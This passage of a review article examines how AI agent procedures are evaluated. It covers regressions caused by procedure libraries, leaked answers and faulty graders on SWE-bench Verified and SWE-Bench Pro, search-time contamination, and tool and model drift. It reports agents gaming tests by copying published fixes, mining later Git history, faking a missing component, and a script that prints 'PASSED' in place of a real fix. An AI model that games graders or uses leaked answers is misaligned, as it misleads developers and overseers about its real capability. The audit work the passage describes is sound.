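They attribute 59 regressions to what they call grounding displacement, in which a procedure leads the agent to the wrong input. One task asked for the difference between US public-works spending in 1934 and in 1946, in millions of dollars. Without procedures, the agent found 549 and 407 and correctly answered 142. With a library of procedures, it followed one for navigating documents, read 949 instead of 549, and subtracted correctly but got the wrong answer, 542.

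Another 14 fall under skill-description osmosis, in which the always-present description of a procedure affects an agent that never opens the procedure. One task asked for an average customs-duty rate. The agent correctly answered 37.708% without procedures, but answered 38.757% with each of the three libraries, even though it opened none of their procedures. Some of the descriptions contained the words "revised" and "customs", and Tank and Nama think these words pushed the agent towards a different set of figures.

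In the third mechanism, verification displacement, the agent skips a check it would otherwise have made because it is following a procedure. In one task, the agent had to give the absolute size of a percentage change. It answered 4.815 without procedures and −4.816 with them, a mistake that rereading the question would have caught. The evidence is thin. Tank and Nama classify even this example as a grounding error, and they found only three regressions that involved a missed check, each of which also involved a grounding error. They put the remaining five regressions in a category for other causes.

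One author assigned all of these labels, and nobody else checked them independently. The labels also depend on comparing single runs. In the customs example, the three matching wrong answers could have occurred even if the libraries had no effect. Suppose the agent answers this question correctly only a quarter of the time, with or without procedures, and usually makes the same mistake when it is wrong. The chance of one correct run followed by three wrong ones is then 0.25 × 0.75³, or about 11%. Among 94 questions, a few such patterns could easily arise by luck.

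A direct test would run each task many times under three conditions: no library, descriptions only, and descriptions with full procedures. Tank and Nama recommend these conditions for future evaluations.

### How far to trust the 59%

The same problem affects the total counts. Tank and Nama ran each task once per condition, and an agent that succeeds only some of the time will produce gains and regressions even if nothing changes. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of success on 30% of the tasks and always gets the same result on each of the others. Two sets of runs with the same procedure would then show, on average, gains on 7.5% of the tasks and regressions on another 7.5% (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5), close to the 7.4% regression rate that Tank and Nama measured.

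On SpreadsheetBench, Codex opened a procedure on at most 1% of tasks, which makes this part of the experiment close to an accidental control. With each library, it still had 23 to 27 regressions, or 6% to 7% of the tasks, along with 28 to 30 gains. Tank and Nama attribute such gains to the procedures' descriptions. Ordinary variation would produce much the same pattern, and the results don't distinguish between the two explanations. Running the agent twice without procedures would have shown how many results change between runs anyway.

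Random variation adds about equally to both counts, so on average it doesn't change the net gain, but it does raise the 59%. If 100 of the gains and 100 of the regressions were due to chance, the real regressions would have cancelled 224 of 453 real gains, or 49%.

The grader also marked some correct answers wrong because it recalculated spreadsheet formulas with software that could not handle some modern functions. In one task the agent answered correctly both with and without procedures, but it used a newer function with them, so the grader counted a regression. Tank and Nama attribute 32 of the 243 regressions on SpreadsheetBench to this fault. They also used better software to recalculate 663 failed runs with formulas in the graded cells, and found that 226 were correct. For GPT-5.4-mini this raised the success rates with procedures by about 11 points. But they rechecked only runs with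 procedures. Some runs without procedures were probably marked wrong for the same reason, so nobody can calculate the corrected gains and regressions from these figures.

Tank and Nama also tested the libraries on the same benchmark they had used to create them. They first ran each agent on it without procedures, had a program collect the recurring causes of failure, and gave those causes to three tools that write procedures. They describe no held-out set. A procedure written from an agent's mistakes on a set of spreadsheets will probably help more with those spreadsheets than with new ones, so the 553 gains probably overstate the benefit on new tasks.

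These problems cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on the case for the four-way count. The count requires no extra runs once someone has run the same tasks both ways, and it identifies tasks that an edit may have broken. A developer can rerun those tasks and keep them as tests for later edits.

### Opening the wrong procedure, or following the right one badly

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined whether an agent opens a suitable procedure and what it does with the instructions, which a comparison of success rates doesn't show. They tested Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro on command-line tasks from three benchmarks. (A different group wrote the *SoK* survey.)

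For each task, a model turned five earlier runs into a procedure. The five runs were all successes, all failures or a mixture. Across the six combinations of agent and benchmark, procedures written only from successes raised the success rate by 11 to 29 points compared with using no procedure. Procedures written only from failures lowered it in all six, by 2 to 11 points.

The gains have the same caveat as Tank and Nama's, and it may be more serious here. Each procedure was tested on the same task whose earlier runs were used to write it, so a procedure written from five successful runs could contain much of the solution. The losses are harder to dismiss, because those procedures made results worse even on the tasks they came from.

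To find out why runs failed, Jiang and colleagues compared 528 sets of three runs on the same task: one with no help, one with cleaned-up records of earlier runs, and one with a procedure made from those records. Agents succeeded in 59.1% of runs with no help, 55.9% with records and 61.9% with a procedure. Procedures beat no help by 2.8 percentage points, but the 95% interval was −2.3 to 8.0, so the difference could be zero. They beat the records more clearly, by 6.1 points. The records often included dead ends and long explorations, and agents using them ran out of time in 10.6% of runs, compared with 4.4% for agents using procedures.

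Procedures almost eliminated failures in setting up software, which fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%. They only slightly reduced how often agents checked their work by reading it instead of running it, from 12.5% to 11.7%. This result, from a different set of tasks than Tank and Nama's, fits their view that procedures tend to describe the method and neglect the final check.

Procedures also brought a new kind of failure, in which the agent misapplied the guidance or ignored it. This happened in 10.0% of the runs with a procedure. Jiang and colleagues describe agents that followed instructions mechanically, missed a condition, or kept an assumption that no longer held. In the refund example, the instructions might say to return money to the original card, and the agent might keep trying after the bank has closed the account. The 10.0% figure combines runs where the agent followed the instructions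 too rigidly with runs where it ignored them, so it does not show how common either problem is.

A language model assigned these labels, and it labelled 10.4% of the runs without a procedure as successes guided by one. Unless the benchmark itself gave those runs access to procedures, this error rate is high enough to make small differences between categories unreliable.

In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave agents a pool of 5 to 100 procedures, one of which the benchmark listed as right for the task. This experiment used GPT-5.4 in place of GPT-5.3-Codex. The right procedure made up 29.6% of those the agents opened when the pool held 5 procedures, but only 3.3% when it held 100. The success rate changed little, going from 36.4% to 39.3%.

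With 100 procedures available, Gemini opened the right one in about two thirds of its runs, but on average only 0.7% of what it opened was right. It would get roughly these numbers by opening all 100 procedures in two runs out of three. The percentage therefore seems to have fallen more because Gemini read everything than because it mistook one procedure for another. The experiment also had no condition without procedures, so the success rate may have stayed steady because the right procedure made little difference to these tasks.

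Agents clearly confused procedures when Jiang and colleagues asked them to choose one without doing the task. They chose correctly 69.8% of the time from pools of 100 unrelated procedures, but only 43.7% of the time when the other procedures resembled the right one. Even a small library can contain procedures that resemble each other, such as a shop's four procedures for refunds, exchanges, cancelled orders and store credit.

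## Audits of leaked test answers and faulty grading

Experiments that compare versions of a procedure usually assume that the agent has not already seen the test answers and that the grading is accurate. Auditors check both assumptions by examining the test cases, the graders and the traces. In 2026 they found serious answer leaks and grading faults in two tests that AI companies had been using to announce new coding models.

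### How a leaked answer raises the score

An agent can get test answers in three ways. The model may have learned them in training, if the test or its solutions were on the public web. The agent may find them during the test, through a web search or in a leftover file. Or a person may write them into the procedure: someone who tunes the refund instructions on the shop's 200 test cases can easily end up adding a line for each failed case, and those lines won't help customers with different orders.

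Suppose a quarter of the cases have leaked, and the agent solves 95% of those and 60% of the clean ones:

0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.6875

The score is 68.75%, but the agent will solve only 60% of new cases. Another procedure that solves 65% of cases without any leaked answers would rank lower, although it would solve more new cases.

In general, the overstatement is p × (a − b), where p is the share of cases that leaked, a is the agent's success rate on those cases, and b is the success rate it would have had on them without the leak. The example assumes that b is 60%, the same as the success rate on the clean cases. If the leaked cases were easier and b were 80%, the overstatement would fall from 8.75 points to 3.75. When an agent finds answers during a run, an auditor can often read p and a from the traces, but measuring b requires closing the leak and running the same cases again.

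Leaks are hard to rule out. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, looked for all three routes in nine entries on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents. They could not rule out any of the 27 possible routes (three per entry), partly because they counted missing evidence as "unknown". They confirmed actual leaks in only four entries, where test material had entered the prompts, worked examples, harness or grader. The two people who coded the evidence for actual leaks agreed on only four of the nine entries before discussing them. One of the entries with a confirmed leak was the airline part of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, note that the leaderboard's team had found leaked data in a τ-bench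 agent with worked examples in its prompt. Such a prompt is similar to an agent procedure.

### Remembered fixes and unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report and the code as it stood before the fix, and passes if its change satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after engineers screened 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark for unfair ones. OpenAI later stopped reporting scores on it, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026).

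OpenAI tested whether models remembered fixes by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the correct fix and the hidden tests, then had 15 turns to elicit details that the other model could know only from training. One judge model rated how much the other model revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not told it too much. For some tasks, the models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description.

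In one exchange, GPT-5.2 received the number of a task from the Django web framework and part of a sentence about not querying the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and method and reproduced the new condition exactly, including its check for a missing password, which the hint had not mentioned.

This is good evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model remembered, so p is unknown, and a model that can recite a fix might also have been able to work it out. Memory does seem to have helped in another Django task, where the hidden tests required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and decided to include it.

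Yang and colleagues tried to measure the effect of memorization more directly. They matched SWE-bench Verified tasks with other bug fixes from the same projects and asked two models, without tools, to guess which file each fix had changed. GPT-4.1 had a correct file among its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the other fixes. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −3 to 23 points, so there may be no effect. The other fixes were public too, so the model may have seen both groups in training.

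OpenAI's audit also examined the grading of 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

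The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because o3 had trouble with them. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 unaudited tasks may contain more. The audit mainly found tests that were too strict, because tests too weak to catch a wrong fix produce passes, and OpenAI left out the tasks that o3 passed reliably.

Leaked answers raise a SWE-bench Verified score and overly strict tests lower it, so the size and direction of the net error are unknown. The errors also interact, because a model that has memorized `edit_only` can pass an unfair test that an equally capable model without that memory will probably fail.

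### The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's probe had found fewer and milder cases of recall on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, so the company recommended that developers switch to it. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review with five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%).

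Many of the tests were again too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for a single space when the hidden test required two. Other tests were too weak, and for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that an incomplete fix could pass.

By then, the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If 27% to 34% of tasks are broken, only 66% to 73% are sound, so at least 8% to 14% of all tasks must have been passed even though they were broken. Weak tests, lucky guesses at unstated requirements and leaked fixes could all have contributed.

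One leak was in SWE-Bench Pro's test environments. Their copies of the projects included Git history (the record of changes to the code) from after the bug was fixed, so an agent could look up the fix with an ordinary command. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on the public environments and on matched copies without the later history. Without that history, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.5% to 50.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 53.7% to 50.0%, and GPT-5.4's from 59.9% to 56.6%. The other ten models' scores changed by about one point or less.

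This kind of leak can make a sensible procedure look much better than it is. Gupta and colleagues added instructions to read a file's history before editing it, which is reasonable advice for a programmer. With these instructions, the score of Qwen3.6 27B, an open model, rose from 51.4% to 66.8% on the public environments. With the later history removed and no added instructions, the model scored 49.7%. Gupta and colleagues report no run that used the instructions with the later history removed, so part of the rise may be genuine. But a developer who chose procedures by score would pick the one with these instructions, and much of its advantage would probably vanish on bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

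The shop would create the same kind of leak if it copied its order database after staff had settled the 200 test requests.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair of the benchmark in which 23 engineers checked every task that the audits had flagged, in 404 hours of work. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark. The 66% figure overstates how much was seriously broken, since 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, often to run a smaller set of tests. But 141 of the repaired or discarded tasks had tests that checked for unstated requirements, 34 had inadequate tests, and 22 had descriptions that gave away part of the solution.

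The repairs confirm that unfair tests had been lowering scores. Among 27 tasks with corrected descriptions, every agent had failed the same 18 before the correction. All the leading systems now solve 15 of them.

Dan and colleagues also found that, with the network open, one leading model had copied published fixes from GitHub, which hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it passed. When they blocked GitHub, the model still passed 237 of those tasks. The loss was 114 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, about a third of what a simple count of copied answers would give. Even 16% may be slightly too high, since results vary between runs.

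Blocking network access exposed a weakness in the grader. Some agents that could not download a software component made a fake one, which passed when the grader ran in the agent's own workspace but failed in a clean copy. A program could also pass the old grader without fixing anything, by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED".

Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4% of the repaired set of 642 tasks. The published fixes are older than the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions do not prevent a model from remembering the fixes.

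### Answers found by searching the web

Deep research agents answer questions through many rounds of web search, and pages about the test sometimes turn up in the results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three types of leak:

- Metadata leakage: the search results include a page that appears to host the benchmark or its source. The detector matches web addresses against a list of patterns.
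- Question leakage: the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording but no answer. The detector measures the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share.
- Answer leakage: the page contains both the question and the answer. A language model makes this judgement. In human checks, it caught 83% of leaked answers on one benchmark with no false alarms, and 95% of its alarms on another were correct.

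Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, found explicit answers to about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and to between 1% and 8% of those in each of five other sets of medical questions.

Wang and colleagues estimate the effect on scores by comparing questions with and without a leak, assuming that the two groups are equally hard. They report inflation of up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. This seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its 20.8% on questions where no benchmark page turned up. But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two points. The rest would have to come from the weaker types of leak, which their own step-by-step analysis did not link to more correct answers on these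 questions.

The assumption of equal difficulty is also doubtful. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, the agent scored 88% when its searches returned a benchmark page and 93% when they didn't. Hard questions probably lead to longer searches, which are more likely to find a leak.

Comparing the agent's answers to the same question before and after it found a leaked answer avoids this problem. On MedMCQA, its tentative answer was right 19% of the time just before the find and 79% just after. The jump is somewhat exaggerated because a missing tentative answer counts as wrong, but the agent was clearly using what it found.

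Wang and colleagues found that the agent's accuracy after an answer leak was about 73% on MedXpertQA, a harder set of exam questions, compared with 41% overall. This contradicts their claim that accuracy exceeds 95% after a leak, however hard the questions are.

Frequent leaks can raise a score only slightly. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks probably added two points at most. The high score without search left little room for leaks to raise it.

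*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring b. It compared search agents' benchmark results with and without a defence that blocks known web sources of benchmark answers and restricts access to local files. The benchmarks included BrowseComp, which asks for facts that take a lot of searching to find. All figures are percentages.

| Agent | Runs with a leak | Success on those, open | Success on those, blocked | Overall, open | Overall, blocked |
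|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 91.6 | 46.5 | 63.4 | 58.3 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 89.1 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 65.9 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 86.9 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 77.8 | 51.9 | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 64.2 | 64.1 |

For Agents-A1, the formula gives 0.112 × 45.1 = 5.1 points, which matches the fall in its overall score. Apodex-mini had more leaks than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but its score fell less because it could answer most of the affected questions without the leaked answers.

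The estimates could be wrong in either direction. The filter blocks GitHub repositories and other pages that an agent might need for an honest search, which would make b too low, but it would miss leaks on sites that aren't on its list. Pang and colleagues also have a stake in the result, because blocking the leaks moves Agents-A1 from above their own agent, Glasseeker-9B, to below it.

Blocking websites does not stop a model from recalling answers it has memorised. Without search, GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the model's broad knowledge, but this kind of test cannot distinguish broad knowledge from memorised answers.

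### What the defences cost

Keeping test cases private, as a shop can by using its own refund records, is only a partial defence against answers learned in training. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort leaks into five types and argue that a private test prevents just one. For example, if a private medical test is based on published case reports, models may have trained on documents that contain its answers. Someone tuning the procedure could also fit it to the private cases if they can read them. OpenAI describes writing private tasks as resource-intensive, and outsiders cannot easily check a test they cannot see.

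Cases written after a model's training ended cannot have appeared in its training data. They need replacing as new models arrive, and a new batch may be easier or harder than the last, which makes scores difficult to compare over time. Some models also have no documented training cutoff, and Yang and colleagues found none for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. New cases can also leak through search once they are online, and Wang and colleagues found leaks even in recent benchmarks.

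Blocking sources prevents the agent from looking up answers during the run. Dan and colleagues let the agent contact only its model, which is practical when the code and tools are already in place. A web research agent needs something to search, so Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents. Either restriction makes the test less like deployment, where the agent has the whole web. The score may then be a better estimate of the true rate under test conditions but a worse guide to performance in deployment.

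Inspecting traces doesn't change the test conditions, but someone has to read the traces. Mohl and colleagues built AI scanners that look for four kinds of fault, including access to answers and broken tools. They calculate that ruling out a fault rate above 5% takes about 75 traces with no detected faults if a human reader catches 80% of faults, and about 120 if a scanner catches half. A perfect reader would need about 60, by the 3/n rule. The scanners found real faults in five widely used benchmarks but missed others.

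Auditors also need access to the traces. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that only 38% of 24 research systems released the random seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run. Even with a trace, auditors often cannot tell that an agent learned an answer in training, since it may simply write the answer down.

Angulo and colleagues point out that a benchmark's creators cannot promise that no agent will find the answers in a later run, so whoever reports a score has to check that run. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) would require every leaderboard to publish an audit trail that includes leakage checks, the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score takes little work once someone has identified the clean cases, but those cases may be easier or harder than the rest.

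These audits do not measure how an agent performs in a given deployment. The repaired SWE-Bench Pro covers 11 open-source projects with carefully written descriptions, so a company with vague bug reports and unusual software cannot work out its own success rate from the 99.4%. In the shop's case, a perfect audit might correct the score from 94% to 88%, but the success rate on customers' requests would still be 79% because those requests and the billing tool have changed. An audit also does not show whether the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

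An audit of the test also cannot determine how often looking up an answer will work in practice. Checking whether someone has already fixed a bug is good programming practice, and an agent that copied fixes during a test may sometimes succeed the same way after release. How often it does depends on how many of its users' problems already have published solutions.

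## Experiments that change the tools and environment

Even a test with no leaked answers and an accurate grader can overstate how often an agent will succeed in deployment if the test environment differs from the live one. The two may differ from the start. For example, the shop's test copy of the billing tool might answer at once, while the live tool takes so long that the agent gives up waiting and sends the refund again. They may also match at release and differ later because of drift. The shop can find an initial mismatch by testing on the live system, or on a closer copy of it, before release. To find drift, it has to keep checking after release.

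### A component that was faster only in the test

In *LLM4LLM*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that write kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a graphics chip. Benchmarks usually run a kernel by itself on random data and compare its speed and output with those of the original. In one case, an agent rewrote a convolution layer, a building block of image-recognition models. The new version ran substantially faster by itself but made the full model slower.

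Zeng and colleagues attribute the reversal to where the data was stored. A graphics chip can read recently used data from a small, fast store called a cache, but it has to fetch other data from its slower main memory. The standalone test supplied newly created data, so both versions had to fetch it from main memory, and the new version did this more efficiently. In the full model, the preceding layer had just produced the data, which was still in the cache. The new version lost its advantage because there was little to fetch from main memory.

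The code was the same in both settings, so its surroundings must have caused the reversal. But the cache is not the only difference between a full model and a standalone test. Zeng and colleagues do not describe a matched control that repeats the standalone test with the data already in the cache.

Standalone tests can miss other problems. A kernel that reads past the end of its data may get a harmless value when it runs alone but crash the full model, where it isn't allowed to read the neighbouring memory. A kernel that speeds up the reading of a prompt may not speed up the writing of the answer, which the model generates one token at a time.

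Zeng and colleagues' system, LLM4LLM, uses the standalone test only as a quick screen. It accepts a kernel if the full model then runs correctly and faster. All ten language models they tried ran faster than in PyTorch's default mode, with average speedups of 3.9 times on one chip and 7.0 times on another. They don't report how many kernels passed alone but failed in the full model, or how the system performs without the final check, so the size of the problem is unknown.

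Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* that a reply from a mock tool does not show that the real tool will work. In their test on WebMall, an online-shopping benchmark, usage quotas interrupted 132 of 171 attempts. Excluding those attempts would leave only 39 to score and hide a problem that customers will also meet if the live service has the same quota.

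### When a website changes

In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) measured how much task success agents lose when a website changes but their skills do not. The agents learned skills on one version each of GitLab (for software projects), Magento (for online shops) and WordPress (for websites). They then attempted 355 tasks on that version and on another version or visual theme. Chen and colleagues also ran both setups with altered page code and with pop-up windows that blocked clicks. The goals, data and grading stayed the same throughout.

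ASI, a method that stores skills as short programs, had a success rate of 53.7% on the original site and 41.8% on the changed one. Pop-ups reduced these rates to 24.4% and 15.8%, respectively.

Stale skills caused only part of these losses. In the hardest condition, the agent called a skill 0.05 times per task on average, so skills that failed when called can account for at most 5 of the 38 points lost. The agent also had to find its way around a new layout and close the pop-ups. The main comparison doesn't include an agent without skills on the same sites, which would show how much the skills contributed. Chen and colleagues recovered some of the loss by having the agent check which actions were possible on the current page, without editing any skills.

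Drift can also come from a company's own additions to its agent. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) kept the model fixed and added tools, skills or sub-agents (other agents it can delegate work to). Success on earlier tasks fell by up to 5.3% with more tools, 4.0% with more skills and 34.7% with more sub-agents.

### Finding assumptions that no longer hold

*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examines skills for outdated assumptions instead of running tasks. It distinguishes eight types of drift. The refund examples in the table are invented, and the last two columns show the results for the paper's system, SkillGuard, with the best of the five language models tested.

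| Type of drift | Example in the refund procedure | Found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL change | The returns policy moves to a new web address | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| Version bump | The billing software goes from version 2.3 to 3.0 | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| API migration | The vendor replaces the set of calls that programs use to issue refunds | 5 of 6 | 5 |
| Dependency update | A code library that the refund script uses changes | 4 of 5 | 2 |
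| Configuration change | The default currency setting changes | 6 of 9 | 5 |
| Deprecation | The vendor announces the end of the partial-refund command | 4 of 6 | 3 |
| Authentication change | The billing tool replaces passwords with short-lived tokens | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| Schema change | The order database splits the customer's name into two fields | 3 of 5 | 2 |

An authentication change here concerns how the agent proves its identity, not what its credentials let it do.

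Whether a change matters depends on how the skill uses what changed. If the refund instructions contain the comment "last tested with version 2.3", the release of version 3.0 doesn't affect the skill. But a script that must install version 2.3 stops working if the vendor withdraws that version. A monitor that only searches for "2.3" would not distinguish these cases.

SkillGuard tries to tell them apart in four steps:

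1. Extract the assumptions. Text patterns pick out web addresses, version numbers, settings and similar items. A language model adds assumptions that the patterns miss, such as the format of a tool's reply. A skill typically yields 15 to 40 items.
2. Decide which are operational. The model labels each item as operational if the skill relies on it and incidental if it doesn't. SkillGuard ignores the incidental ones from then on, including the comment about version 2.3.
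3. Check the operational ones. SkillGuard compares them with a list of known changes, or with live sources such as software registries and the web addresses themselves.
4. Locate the repair. SkillGuard gives a language model the skill, the broken assumption, the passage that contains it, and the old and new values if it knows them. The model writes two corrected versions, and SkillGuard keeps the first that passes a check.

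To test it, Fan and colleagues built DriftBench, a set of 880 pairs. Of these, 281 contain a drift. A language model proposed 174 of the drifts, and the other 107 come from real software registries and release notes. The remaining 599 pairs are controls that should raise no alarm. Nothing changes in 49 of them, only the formatting changes in 300, and in 250 a value changes that the skill doesn't depend on. People checked a random fifth of the pairs and corrected details in 14, but did not overturn any drift or no-drift label.

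Simple probes that check every address and version gave false alarms on 40% of controls, while SkillGuard gave none on 599 controls. The two figures probably don't come from the same set of cases. The probes caught 30% of drifts, and at these rates about 26% of their alarms on all of DriftBench would have been correct, but Fan and colleagues report 60%. The 250 controls with a changed value are a harder test than the rest, and SkillGuard's lack of false alarms on those alone is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 1.5%.

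Because SkillGuard is cautious, it misses some real drifts. It found 76% of known drifts with the best model (32 of the 42 in the table) and between 24% and 62% with the other four.

In a live study of 49 real skills, Fan and colleagues first recorded which ones had drifted, then ran SkillGuard. It flagged 14 skills, 12 of them correctly, for a precision of 86%, and missed 10 of the 22 that had drifted. They call the 86% conservative because a later review judged the two apparent false alarms to be real drift. One of the two was a documentation page that redirected visitors to a new address, a kind of change they describe in their introduction as one that may be harmless, so a skill can count as drifted in this study and still work.

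### What the repair test shows

When Fan and colleagues told a language model only that a skill was stale, it repaired 2 of 20 skills (10%). When they gave it SkillGuard's record of the broken assumption, it repaired 25 of 32 (78%). Locating the fault probably explains only part of this difference. A repair passes the main check if the text contains the new value and not the old one, and a model that knows only that a skill is stale has to guess the new value. When they gave the model a plain description of the change, it repaired 12 of 20 (60%), which is not significantly different from 78%.

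The 78% also excludes the drifts that SkillGuard missed. It found and repaired 25 of the 42 drifts, or 60%. In a separate simulation of live monitoring, it found 8 of 11 drifted skills and repaired 3.

A repair can pass the check and still be wrong, because the check largely matches text. *Agent Skills Under Change* (Yuan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment tool that changes both a field's name and the unit of the amount. Suppose the shop's billing tool used to take cents in a field called `amount_cents` and now takes dollars in `amount`. If the record of the change mentions only the name, replacing the old name everywhere will satisfy the check. But the procedure will still send 4000 for a $40 refund, and the customer will receive $4,000.

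The vendor could also change the field's unit but keep its name. SkillGuard would then find no changed name, and the tool would accept the call without an error. An agent may also miss the change. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. Renamed fields are easier to catch. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested a small model with renamed fields, outdated examples and extra tools. An automatic validator could detect most of the resulting failures.

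The shop could detect a change in units by regularly refunding a small sum to its own test card and checking how much arrives. Fan and colleagues treat running the skill as the ideal check and other checks as weaker substitutes, because running it requires a working copy of everything the skill uses.

Agents can update a skill poorly even when they have complete information about what changed. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) gave six agents the full code changes from 105 software releases and asked them to update skills written for the previous versions. Their scores ranged from 30% to 70% on a measure that combines how much outdated text they changed with how much valid text they left alone. Every release made some lines in the skills outdated, typically about 92, but the researchers selected the releases, so this doesn't show how often a release makes a skill outdated. An outdated line also doesn't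 necessarily make a task fail.

Updating a procedure can introduce errors. Yuan and colleagues applied four sequences of 16 changes to skills. When a model rewrote everything each time, one mistake persisted through eight versions and was saved in a recovery copy. A system that edited only the affected parts kept all 64 versions correct, though it also had automatic repairs that the rewriting model lacked. The researchers checked the stored information, not whether an agent could complete its tasks. Keeping the old procedure would also have been risky, since it may no longer fit the changed tools.

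### Replacing the model under a fixed procedure

The model is also part of a procedure's environment, and its provider can change it without telling anyone. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers update a model's weights, safety policies and supporting software without changing its address. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

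Developers can often request a date-stamped version of a model, which is supposed to stay the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports tests of how strongly grading by one such version of GPT-4o influenced an agent that adapts to the grades. The influence was large on average across eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls an unannounced update to the model the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the measuring software could also produce exactly zero every time.

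Providers also retire models openly. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema et al., 2025) describes a case at Tursio, whose search product turns questions into database queries. Tursio's prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k. After that model's retirement was announced, the same prompts passed 98% of tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models made errors such as inventing column names and failing to sort results by date when a question asked for a trend "over time". Prompts with explicit rules for such cases passed every test on GPT-4.1.

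OpenAI warned in its GPT-4.1 guide that the model follows instructions more closely and infers fewer unstated rules. A refund procedure that omits the step of subtracting an earlier partial refund might therefore work on one model and overpay on its successor. The Tursio percentages are weaker evidence than they look because neither 100% comes from a held-out set. The company had used these tests to maintain its old prompts and had revised the new ones until they passed.

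A higher average score can also hide regressions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared older and newer versions of small open models. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the older versions solved 43 to 125 of the problems analyzed, and the newer versions failed 10 to 17 of those. Each model always chose its most probable next token, so random sampling does not explain the losses. The models answered single questions and did not act as agents.

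Detailed instructions may be especially likely to fail when the model changes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) kept prompts fixed while changing the model that judged whether documents were relevant to a search. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of the judgements wrong that Llama 3 had got right. A prompt that divided the judgement into rigid steps led to more of these regressions in nearly every model family. The paper suggests that a small change in the model can alter one step and thereby the final answer, and agent procedures often have many such steps.

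Some of an agent's results change from run to run even if the model stays the same. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that rerunning the same agent on 45 hard tasks changed the outcome of 13% of them, while switching models changed 26%. If the shop sees a quarter of its test results change after a model upgrade, about half of those changes could be due to chance.

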